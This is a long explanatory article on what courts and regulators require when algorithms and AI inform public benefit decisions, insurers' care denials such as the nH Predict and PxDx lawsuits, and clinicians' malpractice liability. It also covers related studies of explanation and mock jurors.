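In 2017, the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, considered permits that the government had granted using software called AERIUS. The software calculated how much nitrogen from farms and other projects would reach protected nature areas, but objectors couldn't check the calculations. The court warned that partly automated decisions can become a black box to the people affected and put them in a weaker position than the government. It required the responsible authorities to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the software in full, in good time and without waiting for a request.

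This is mostly system documentation, which helps someone challenge an assumption that affects everyone, such as how far nitrogen travels. But a person whose care hours fell would also need to know what the system had recorded about her.

In 2020 the District Court of The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined records such as benefits, tax and housing data to flag people who might be committing fraud. The court based its ruling on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, not on the duty to give reasons. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found the law behind SyRI too opaque to justify the intrusion into private life. The government said that the system only compared data and did not use more advanced methods such as deep learning. But it had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so the court couldn't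 check this claim and the government couldn't use them as evidence in its defence.

The most far-reaching ruling came from Italy's Council of State in April 2019. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign teachers to schools, and some were sent far from home to posts they hadn't asked for, while lower-ranked colleagues got better ones. The court held that because no one could understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts, the procedure was defective and therefore invalid. The ministry had to be able to translate the technical formula into the legal rule it applied, so that teachers and judges could assess it.

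In December 2019 the same court set out three principles. People must be able to know that an automated process exists and understand its logic, a human must be able to check and overrule the result, and the algorithm must not discriminate. The court also refused to let the developer's confidentiality outweigh the right to an explanation. That is stricter than the CJEU's later approach in Dun & Bradstreet, which leaves a court or regulator to weigh trade secrets case by case. There is good reason to give public bodies less protection, because they usually choose their suppliers and can require disclosure in the contract.

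### What would satisfy a court if the model were a real black box?

None of these courts faced a model that its owner couldn't explain. Idaho's tool added and subtracted dollars, Arkansas's sorted people into tiers, and West Virginia's formula came from a statistical analysis that the contractor could presumably have written out. People couldn't understand the decisions because the methods were secret or the letters were bad. An agency can fix those problems by publishing tables and rewriting notices, but a neural network would be harder to explain.

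Suppose an agency uses a neural network to set hours of care, and a woman's allowance falls from 40 hours a week to 25. To meet the standards in these rulings, the agency would first have to show her the inputs, meaning this year's and last year's assessment answers and who or what supplied them. If the assessor has recorded that she can now dress herself, she can dispute that entry.

The agency would also have to state the rule it applied, which is difficult with a neural network because a list of Shapley values is not a rule. The agency could instead run this year's model on last year's answers. If the result is 40 hours, the changed answers account for the cut. If it is 25, the change in her recorded needs made no difference and the cut came from a change in the model. The letter should say so instead of implying that she has improved.

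That experiment would explain the change, but it might not provide an ascertainable standard. She could fairly ask why someone with her needs should get 25 hours, and "the model predicts it" is no better an answer than West Virginia's. An agency could avoid the problem by setting the hours from a published table and using the network only to find assessments that need a second look.

A person challenging the decision would need a way to find errors in it. In Idaho that meant bringing the assessment booklet to the hearing, and in West Virginia it meant a table that anyone could add up. For a neural network, an independent person would probably need to be able to run the version that produced her result. The agency would also need to test the model regularly, because one person can seldom discover that it underestimates a whole group.

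Finally, a human must be able to answer for the result and change it. Idaho's hearing officers could send a decision back but couldn't raise a budget, and Arkansas's nurses couldn't move anyone to another tier. An official who can add hours still needs to understand the case well enough to know when to add them. Otherwise she is in the same position as the West Virginia official who had to defend a formula she didn't know.

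A claimant who wins completely may only get a proper decision, which could still award 25 hours. Getting that decision can also take a very long time. Idaho agreed in 2016 to develop a new system, but the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that the state has yet to introduce a fair one, and that in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the process.

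## What must a health insurer disclose when AI helps to deny care?

Private insurers generally don't have to meet the constitutional standard that public agencies do, so a patient whose insurer stops paying must rely on insurance regulations and the terms of her plan. These usually entitle her to the reasons for the decision, and some require a clinician to make it. None of the main US rules gives her a right to know why a model produced a particular output.

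### Where a tool enters the decision

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's own account of how naviHealth handles a nursing-home stay:

1. nH Predict estimates the length of the stay from the records of similar patients.
2. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to help decide when to review the case.
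3. At each review, the coordinator collects records from the nursing home. She can approve more days but can't refuse them.
4. If she can't tell whether the stay is still medically necessary, she refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician and makes the decision.
5. If the medical director refuses, the patient gets a standard notice that cover is ending.
6. If the patient appeals, she also gets a detailed explanation.

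Someone could explain something at almost every step, but the patient sees little of it.

| Point in the process | What someone could explain | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Which facts about the patient led to the number of days | Insurer's staff, if anyone |
| Review | Which medical facts the reviewer relied on, and whether she used the prediction | Insurer's staff |
| First notice | When cover ends and how to appeal | Patient |
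| Detailed notice | Why the patient no longer meets the criteria | Patient who appeals |
| Appeal ruling | Why the outside reviewer agreed or disagreed | Patient and insurer |

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict guides staff but doesn't make decisions, and that only medical directors refuse care, without relying on the tool. One known record suggests otherwise, because a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day prediction just before Frances Walter's cover ended. But that was in 2019 and for a different insurer, and one file can't show what about 122 medical directors normally do.

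A prediction can also affect who loses cover even if no physician sees it, because it helps to set the dates of the reviews. If each review has a 10% risk of a mistaken refusal, a patient who faces two reviews has a 19% chance of at least one, and a patient who faces five has a 41% chance. If a short prediction leads to earlier and more frequent reviews, it therefore raises the risk of denial even though a physician makes every decision. UnitedHealth replies that Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway and that coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgement.

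Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system checks whether the diagnosis on a bill is one that Cigna accepts for the test or treatment, usually after the patient has had it. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used the system to reject over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna responded that PxDx speeds up payment for common, inexpensive services and doesn't stop anyone from getting care. In its court filing, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". A fixed procedure for comparing codes is an algorithm by the usual definition, but explaining its decisions doesn't require Shapley values. Cigna could tell the patient that her diagnosis was not one it accepts for that test.

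### Employer plans

The federal rules for private employers' health plans, made under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), come closest to giving patients access to a tool's output. A denial notice must give the specific reasons and the plan terms behind them. If the insurer relied on an internal rule, guideline or protocol, it must include the rule or offer a free copy. If it decided the care was not medically necessary, it must explain the clinical judgement or offer to do so on request.

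A patient who appeals can also get free copies of all documents relevant to her claim. These include anything the insurer considered or generated while making the decision, whether or not the insurer relied on it. So if an employer plan's file contains a length-of-stay prediction, the patient should be able to get it without proving that it influenced the decision. But nobody would have to tell her how the model arrived at the prediction.

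The regulation dates from 2000 and doesn't say whether a model itself counts as an internal rule or similar criterion. PxDx's list of accepted diagnoses easily fits that description. A neural network has no written rule to copy, and an insurer could argue that its output is only information for the reviewer. The patient could reply that an output works as a rule if staff almost always follow it.

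### Medicare Advantage

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, sent insurers guidance on how this applies to algorithms. An insurer may use an algorithm to assist with a decision. But the insurer can't end nursing-home care based on a predicted length of stay alone, and must reassess the patient's condition before sending notice that care will end. Coverage criteria must be public, so an algorithm can't apply hidden ones.

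Under these rules, an insurer could not stop paying on day 17 merely because a model had predicted 16.6 days. It could stop if a physician read the notes, found that the patient no longer met Medicare's criteria and explained why. The insurer would not have to explain or even mention the prediction. CMS proposed further rules on AI in Medicare Advantage in late 2024 but left them out of the final version in April 2025.

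UnitedHealth confirms in a footnote to its memorandum that members get the detailed explanation only if they appeal. A patient therefore has to decide whether to appeal before she learns the full reasons for the denial. She usually has very little time to decide, since the first notice may come only two days before cover ends.

### Prior authorisation from 2026

Some care needs the insurer's approval in advance, known as prior authorisation. Since January 2026, a CMS rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers, Medicaid programmes and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace to give the doctor or hospital a specific reason whenever they refuse prior authorisation. The rule doesn't cover drugs or employer plans.

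An insurer might give a specific reason by citing the criterion that the patient failed to meet or explaining why she doesn't need the service. The doctor can then correct a mistake or send a missing test result. However, an insurer can comply with a requirement to state its reasons without revealing that it used AI.

### State laws

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified professional, not AI, to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An AI tool may help with the review, but it must use the patient's own clinical circumstances and can't rely solely on data about a group. Separate California rules already entitled patients to the clinical reasons for a decision and the criteria used. SB 1120 also lets state regulators inspect the tool, which gives them more access than patients get.

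Other states limit AI's role differently. Nebraska doesn't allow AI to be the sole basis for a denial and requires insurers to disclose that they use AI. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgement. Texas prohibits an automated system from making a denial "wholly or partly". If a nurse scheduled a review because of a prediction and a physician then refused to cover more days, the insurer would probably be complying with Nebraska's law. In Texas, a lawyer could at least argue that the system had partly made the decision.

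These laws leave out many patients. Federal law generally prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage coverage decisions or applying their insurance laws to health plans that employers fund themselves. SB 1120 would therefore not have helped someone in Walter's position, even in California.

| Rules | Reasons the patient or doctor gets | Explanation of the model |
|---|---|---|
| ERISA, employer plans | Specific reasons, plan terms and criteria | None required, but the output may be in the claim file |
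| Medicare Advantage | Reasons based on the individual's condition | None required |
| CMS prior-authorisation rule | A specific reason for the refusal | None required |
| California SB 1120 and related rules | Clinical reasons and criteria | None for patients, but regulators can inspect the tool |

### Medicare's own pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required prior authorisation. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Under the pilot, technology companies use AI to help review requests for some services that CMS considers prone to overuse, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. A provider can either ask for approval before treatment or treat the patient first and face a review before Medicare pays.

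Software can't issue a refusal by itself. A licensed clinician must decide that the request fails Medicare's existing coverage criteria, and the company must tell the provider which requirements were not met. The provider can discuss the case with a clinician and resubmit the request as often as it likes. If it provides the care without approval and Medicare refuses to pay, the usual appeals apply.

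The pilot's main weakness is that CMS pays the companies a share of the money that Medicare saves. CMS adjusts the payment for the quality of their work, but a company still has a reason to prefer a model that finds more grounds for refusal. A clinician's explanation of each refusal wouldn't reveal such a bias. To detect it, CMS would have to compare refusal rates between companies and have independent clinicians recheck a sample of cases.

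### *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

The best-known lawsuit about AI and denials began in Minnesota in November 2023. The plaintiffs, who include Gene Lokken's estate and other patients and their representatives, allege that UnitedHealth used an AI tool, nH Predict, in place of physicians. Lokken went into hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle, and later received physical therapy. UnitedHealth stopped covering his care. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) acknowledges that his later care was not covered and that appeals were made on his behalf, but denies wrongdoing.

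Hilton (2025), in *Minnesota judge*, reports that Judge John Tunheim dismissed the claims for negligence and unfair insurance practices in February 2025. The Medicare Act overrides most state-law claims about Medicare Advantage coverage, and deciding the dismissed claims would have involved the court in the question of whether patients were entitled to more care. The judge kept the claims for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith, because UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In June 2025 he added that the contract claims covered only breaches of those documents.

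The case is therefore mainly about who made the decisions. UnitedHealth could win if physicians really made them, even if nobody can explain any of the tool's predictions. If the tool made the decisions, even an excellent explanation of its output would not be a defence, because the contract promised a human decision.

The patients had also alleged that UnitedHealth broke a promise to list all the reasons for a denial accurately. UnitedHealth says it promised only a written statement "that explains why we said no", and it maintains in its latest answer that the court has already dismissed this part of the claim. The CMS rule against relying on predictions doesn't help the patients much either, because many of the denials in the suit, which run from 2022 to March 2024, came before the rule, and the surviving claims depend on the plan's terms.

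#### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

The most important ruling on access to nH Predict is the *Order* (2026) that Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota issued on 9 March. UnitedHealth had already produced nearly 55,000 pages but objected to many of the patients' requests. The judge allowed some and refused others.

| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth need not produce |
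|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals and its expected benefits | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines it is based on |
| Policies and training for nursing-home decisions since 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where naviHealth doesn't use the tool |
| Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
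| Projected savings on care after a hospital stay from buying naviHealth | The value and revenue of its businesses |
| Government investigations of its use of AI in decisions about such care | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |

UnitedHealth must also hand over documents about its internal AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict, and name the board's members. It must identify the medical directors and coordinators involved in ending cover for 300 patients in the proposed class.

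The judge didn't think the source code and data were relevant to a contract claim. That is sensible up to a point, because model weights wouldn't show whether a physician ignored the prediction. Instructions to staff and the way managers judged their work would be much better evidence. According to Healthcare Dive, the lawsuit draws on reporting by STAT that the company pressured employees to follow the predicted dates.

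But without the data and rules, the patients can't run the model with one fact changed, or find out whether the stays it predicts are too short. For example, if insurers had cut earlier patients' stays short, a model trained on those stays could repeat the problem, and the patients would need the training data to check.

The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase justifies a closer look at the company's records, but it doesn't show how much the tool contributed, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and review process.

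#### Where the case stands

UnitedHealth originally had three weeks to comply. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs* reports that the company asked for more time because some records were nearly nine years old. In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) gave it another extension.

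In the latest dispute, the patients argue that they overpaid for their insurance because UnitedHealth promised a review by clinicians and didn't provide it. UnitedHealth now relies on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the patients objected that this defence came far too late and cited an earlier case in which the doctrine didn't protect an insurer that hadn't told the regulator about the disputed practice. What UnitedHealth told Medicare about nH Predict could therefore become important.

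According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), the judge allowed the new defence on 1 September, gave the patients until 14 October to name their experts, and told both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines. Those deadlines may therefore move from the dates in the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), which gave the patients until 31 December to ask for a class action and said the case was to be ready for trial in December 2027. No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts.

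A class action would let the named patients sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, but they need to show that nH Predict affected decisions systematically. UnitedHealth argues that every case depends on its own facts. If physicians did assess each patient individually, that would support UnitedHealth's defence to the contract claim and make a class action harder to justify.

### Does nH Predict have a 90% error rate?

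The claim that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time comes from the lawsuits, and no court has found it to be true. It was still circulating in September 2026, when Potter wrote about a social media post that had presented the UnitedHealth case as breaking news. The figure is based on how often patients win when they appeal. According to a summary on JD Supra, the similar lawsuit against Humana alleges that about 90% of appeals succeed but only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

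Suppose both figures are right and an insurer issues 100,000 denials. Patients appeal 200 of them and win 180. We know almost nothing about the other 99,800. If $u$ is the share of those that were wrong, the share of all denials that were wrong is

$$e = 0.002 \times 0.9 + 0.998 \times u$$

The overall error rate is about 5.2% if 5% of the unappealed denials were wrong, and about 60.1% if 60% were wrong. The 90% success rate makes almost no difference.

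As with the disputed budgets in Idaho, appeals probably attract the strongest cases, so 90% is likely too high for denials in general. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or have nobody to help them, so the figure isn't proof that the other denials were sound. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean that the original decision was wrong, because the patient may have sent new records or the insurer may have found it easier to pay than to argue.

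Even a true error rate for denials would not measure the accuracy of nH Predict, because the model predicts a number of days, and a physician could wrongly end a stay that it had predicted accurately. Independent clinicians would need to review a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed, to find how many were wrong. Researchers would need to test the model separately by comparing its predictions with the time patients actually needed, rather than the time their insurers paid for.

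### The cases against Humana and Cigna

Humana also uses nH Predict for Medicare Advantage patients, and the patients suing the company put more weight on disclosure. They allege that Humana's staff refused to give them their nH Predict reports, so they couldn't find out the real basis for a denial. They also allege that Humana pays when an appeal reaches an administrative law judge, which keeps the tool from closer scrutiny. Humana has said that it keeps a human in the loop wherever it uses AI.

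The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) found that the patients didn't have to finish Medicare's appeals process before pursuing their contract and good-faith claims. The judge reasoned that these claims concerned the process customers had paid for, and that the patients could prove them without showing that any particular denial was wrong. The proposed class for these claims also included customers who had never asked for benefits. She was only deciding whether the case could continue, so she had to take the allegations as true.

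Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that claims for fraud and unjust enrichment also survived. The missing disclosure matters more here than in *Lokken* because the fraud claim rests on customers saying they would not have bought the insurance, or paid as much for it, if they had known about the tool. An insurer could reduce the risk of such a claim by accurately describing its use of AI when it sells the plan, without explaining individual predictions.

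The case against Cigna shows why patients may need to know whether a tool was involved in a denial. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that three patients lacked the right to sue over Cigna's PxDx tool, after Cigna submitted a statement from one of its doctors. Cigna argued that PxDx hadn't denied their claims. If denial notices had to name the tool the insurer used, patients could check whether PxDx was involved before going to court.

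The *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) dates the ruling to 31 March 2025. Cigna's answer records that the judge dismissed all the patients' claims for benefits under ERISA, as well as the same three patients' claims under another part of ERISA and California's unfair competition law. By August 2026 only two patients remained in the case. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) reports that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages and that the two sides were sharing witnesses with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut.

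| | UnitedHealth | Humana | Cigna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | nH Predict | nH Predict | PxDx |
| Latest main ruling on the claims | February 2025, clarified in June | August 2025 | March 2025 |
| Surviving claims | Contract and good faith | Contract, good faith, unjust enrichment and fraud | Two patients' claims under ERISA and California's unfair competition law |
| Deadline for seeking a class action | 31 December 2026, but may change | 15 October 2026 | 29 October 2026, as proposed by both sides |

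The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) sets the Humana deadlines and gives Humana until 13 January 2027 to respond. Under these schedules, none of the three judges will have the full arguments about a class action before March 2027.

The patients suing UnitedHealth and Humana have been able to continue with their contract claims because they challenged the insurers' decision process instead of asking the court to decide whether they needed more care. As a result, they may recover at most part of their premiums on those claims. A patient who needs another week in a nursing home still has to appeal the denial itself.

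## Does an explanation protect a clinician from a malpractice finding?

An AI model's explanation can protect a clinician from a malpractice finding, but only if it gave her a good reason for what she did. The court asks whether she acted reasonably given what she knew at the time, and she has to justify her own decision. The explanation can also count against her if it contained a warning that a competent colleague would have noticed.

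### Following and rejecting a suggestion

Suppose a patient comes to hospital with signs of a stroke. A clot-dissolving drug could save him if a clot is the cause, but it could kill him if his brain is bleeding. Software analyses his CT scan and reports whether it detects a bleed, and a radiologist decides whether to accept the result.

| | The software is right | The software is wrong |
|---|---|---|
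| **The radiologist follows it** | The patient gets the right treatment and normally has no claim | The patient may have a claim if a competent radiologist would have noticed the mistake |
| **The radiologist rejects it** | The patient may have a claim if the radiologist had no good reason to disagree | The patient gets the right treatment and normally has no claim |

If the software misses a bleed and the radiologist agrees with it, an explanation could help either side in a malpractice case. If the software displayed a note that the patient moved during the scan and the image was blurred, a radiologist who ignored it is in a worse position than one whose software displayed no such note.

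In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) argues that doctors may be liable if they fail to test a prediction that its own heat map contradicts. When a patient's life is at stake, the lack of any visible rationale may alone oblige the doctor to investigate further. But if ordinary tests independently confirm the software's answer, Berz considers it reasonable to rely on it, even if the software's workings are obscure. Because heat maps are often imprecise, ignoring an odd one is weaker evidence of carelessness than a jury might think.

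If the software finds the bleed and the radiologist rejects its answer, she needs a good reason. Here an explanation gives her something specific to respond to. If the software outlined a bright spot, she may be able to show that the spot looked just like a harmless calcium deposit. Without the outline, she can only say that she looked at the scan and saw no bleed.

US courts have traditionally asked whether a doctor used the skill and knowledge that doctors normally have. Some states now ask more broadly what a reasonable physician would have done, as Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer explain in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). If most radiologists never open the heat map that explains the software's suggestion, a radiologist who ignored it can argue under the traditional standard that she did what her colleagues do. Under the broader standard, a jury could more easily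 decide that they should all have looked.

Custom also affects whether a doctor has to use AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a transitional period in which using medical AI is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent.

### The English tests

English courts start from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without muscle relaxants or physical restraint. Medical opinion was divided on those precautions, and his claim failed. Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree.

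Under *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the opinion must also have a logical basis, so experts defending a practice must have weighed its risks and benefits. Judges can therefore reject a professional consensus that has become indefensible, for example because technology has improved. Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), in which the court was willing to scrutinise a doctor's failure to refer a patient for available tests when the chance of serious harm was small.

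A radiologist who followed a wrong suggestion could defend herself under *Bolam* by calling experts who say that responsible radiologists rely on this software for this kind of scan. Under *Bolitho*, the judge could then ask why they rely on it. "It was right in 96% of cases at three hospitals like ours" might be a logical answer, although it wouldn't excuse her for missing a bleed that was obvious on the scan. Neither test requires her to know why the software made the suggestion.

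English courts expect a doctor who departs from established guidelines, such as those of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), to give reasons for doing so. The doctor might refer to a SHAP chart showing what influenced the software, but the chart would not be a substitute for the doctor's own reasons.

System documentation can create duties as well as defences. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), doctors have had to tell patients about risks that a reasonable person would consider significant. Berz argues that if a tool is known to perform worse for a particular group, a doctor may have to warn a patient who belongs to it. If nobody has tested the tool on that group, the doctor may not have to say so, because the duty covers significant risks to the patient, not abstract uncertainty. This gives hospitals an incentive not to look for weaknesses, although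 a doctor could be negligent for relying on a tool that nobody has tested on patients like hers.

### Can superior accuracy create a duty to use AI?

In 2019 the law professor Michael Froomkin and colleagues predicted that once machines are demonstrably better than doctors at diagnosis, malpractice law will require doctors to use them in some fields. Berz quotes this prediction and argues that good statistics are not enough to create such a duty.

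Berz's framework has two stages. Before a hospital adopts a tool, clinicians must be able to find out what it is for, what data it learned from and where it performs badly ("pre-deployment transparency"). A regulator must also have approved the tool, and a body such as NICE must have endorsed it. A doctor could have a duty to use the tool only after these conditions are met.

A duty to *follow* a particular suggestion would also require "post-deployment interpretability", which means the doctor can understand in clinical terms why the tool made the suggestion. If all these conditions hold, a doctor who ignores the tool needs a proper reason, such as evidence that the patient is unlike those it was designed for, and vague unease would not be enough. Berz accepts that doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI. The framework covers predictive models, not language models.

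The best argument for Berz's position is that a tool can be accurate overall but bad for some patients. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 10% of patients in every group. A tool cuts the error rate to 5% among 900 patients from the majority but raises it to 20% among 100 patients from a minority. Total errors fall from 100 to 65, but a doctor would still be right to distrust the tool for a patient from the minority. A duty that depended only on overall accuracy would penalise her for giving that patient better care.

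Berz also argues that a tool which outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor. That is true, but it fits poorly with the objective standard of care, which Berz accepts. Under that standard, a doctor who is worse than average can't use her own weakness as a defence. If a tool is better than ordinarily competent doctors, that is surely relevant to what patients can expect.

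Supporters of the accuracy view can also compare AI with poorly understood drugs. Berz replies that drugs must meet clear standards of safety and effectiveness, while the standards for AI are underdeveloped. This is a good reason to demand better trials, but it implies that good trials could justify a duty to use a tool even if nobody could explain its individual outputs. In the example of the 1,000 patients, error rates for each group, which are system documentation, would reveal the problem without a heat map.

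An explanation matters more when the question is whether to follow one suggestion, because the doctor may have information about the patient that the tool lacks. But Berz suggests that LIME, SHAP and saliency maps could provide the explanation, and these can misrepresent what a model did. A vendor could satisfy the condition with an explanation that is merely plausible, while a more accurate tool without an explanation could never create a duty. Some of Berz's other suggestions seem more useful, such as showing how uncertain the prediction is and whether the patient falls outside the range of the training data.

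### When is it safer to follow the software?

*Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) considers what clinicians would do if they only wanted to minimise their own liability. It compares an "Oracle", which gives answers without explanations, with an "AI Colleague", which can justify its conclusions as well as a doctor could.

Let $p$ be the probability that the suggestion is right and $L$ the clinician's loss if she bears full liability. If she follows a wrong suggestion from an Oracle, she may be able to share the blame with the manufacturer, so her payoff is $X$, a negative number between $-L$ and 0. If she makes the right decision, she loses nothing. Her average payoffs are

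$$\text{following}=(1-p)X \qquad\qquad \text{rejecting}=-pL$$

and these are equal when

$$p=\frac{X}{X-L}$$

With $L=100$ and $X=-50$, for example, the break-even point is $-50/-150$, or one-third. Following the suggestion is then safer for the clinician if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. Any tool that a regulator would approve should do better than that, so the clinician has an incentive to always agree with it. Wei and colleagues call this a new form of defensive medicine, in which doctors choose what protects them from lawsuits instead of what is best for the patient.

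An explanation can change the clinician's estimate of $p$ for a particular patient. Suppose the software is right about 70% of the bleeds it reports, and it outlines the suspicious spot. If the radiologist recognises the spot as a calcium deposit, she might lower her estimate to 20%. Her expected loss is now 40 if she follows the software and 20 if she rejects it, so rejecting has become safer.

But the explanation also means she can no longer say that nobody could have seen the mistake, so Wei and colleagues assume that she bears full liability for following a wrong suggestion. $X$ becomes $-100$, and the break-even point rises from one-third to one-half.

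| Chance that the suggestion is right | Expected loss from following, blame shared | Expected loss from following, full blame | Expected loss from rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| 33% | 33 | 67 | 33 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 70% | 15 | 30 | 70 |
| 90% | 5 | 10 | 90 |

At 70%, a clinician who follows every suggestion doubles her expected loss, from 15 to 30, if the tool explains itself. She can reduce it by checking the explanations. In the model, her diligence is $k$ and the quality of the explanation is $E$, both on a scale from 0 to 1. She catches a share $kpE$ of the wrong suggestions and mistakenly rejects a share $(1-k)(1-pE)$ of the right ones. Her expected loss is

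$$(1-kpE)(1-p)L+(1-k)(1-pE)\,pL$$

With $p=0.7$ and a perfect explanation, the clinician's expected loss from checking is $51-42k$. Checking is better than automatic agreement if $k$ is above 0.5, and Wei and colleagues conclude that a good explanation encourages even less diligent clinicians to think for themselves. That would be good for patients. But a clinician who blindly followed the Oracle would lose only 15 on average, and she would need a $k$ above about 0.86 to do better with the AI Colleague. On these numbers, even a perfect explanation increases liability for all but very diligent clinicians.

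#### The model's assumptions

The losses are invented, and the model treats all mistakes as equally costly, although missing a bleed is much worse than ordering an unnecessary second scan. The model also assumes that a clinician who rejects a correct suggestion always bears full liability. Under *Bolam*, she would not be liable if responsible doctors would have done the same. Finally, it assumes that rejecting a wrong suggestion always protects her from liability, although she might replace it with a different wrong diagnosis. Wei and colleagues partly acknowledge this last problem, noting that disagreement may not be enough to avoid liability in practice.

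It is also doubtful that better explanations help clinicians catch more errors. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a plain answer. If an explanation doesn't help a clinician catch an error but a court thinks it should have, she loses her excuse for missing it.

She also needs a realistic value for $p$, which isn't the same as the advertised accuracy. Berz gives the example of a mammogram test that detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. If 1% of the women have cancer, then out of 10,000 the test correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 891. A positive result is therefore right only about 9% of the time, though doctors often assume it is closer to 90%. An explanation that mentioned how rare the disease is would do more to correct that assumption than one that highlighted part of the image.

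Wei and colleagues argue that the manufacturer could be solely responsible if a misleading explanation caused a mistake that a diligent doctor could not have detected. That seems fair, but the doctor would need to prove that the explanation misrepresented the model, and that is hard to do even in a laboratory.

### What do mock jurors think?

Under the model's assumptions, courts punish a doctor more for rejecting correct advice than for following incorrect advice. Tobia and colleagues tested this in March 2020 with a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults, of whom 1,356 passed the checks for inclusion. Each read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a non-standard one (4,500 mg), and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed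 the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

The participants gave the lowest rating to a doctor who rejected standard advice, and they rated a doctor who accepted non-standard advice slightly higher than one who rejected it. Legal scholars had warned instead that accepting non-standard advice would expose doctors to lawsuits.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case. The table shows the average ratings. The article gives the physicians' rating of a doctor who accepted non-standard advice as 60.07, evidently a misprint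 for 6.07.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups preferred a doctor who accepted standard advice to one who rejected it, but the gap among US adults shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7. The two samples came from different survey companies, so this doesn't prove that attitudes changed. The physicians were the most forgiving, with an average above the midpoint of 4 in every scenario. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that all three of their groups value both standard care and following the AI. This conclusion is weakly supported for the physicians, because they rated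 a doctor who accepted AI advice almost identically whether or not the advice was standard.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021), in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability for Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, warn that if following AI protects doctors from liability, they are more likely to rely on it even when its advice is counterintuitive.

#### The missed brain bleed

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked people for a verdict instead of a rating. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 1,334 adults read about radiologists who had missed an abnormality and were being sued. In a case where the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, just over 56% sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, 50.0% when AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when AI had found it.

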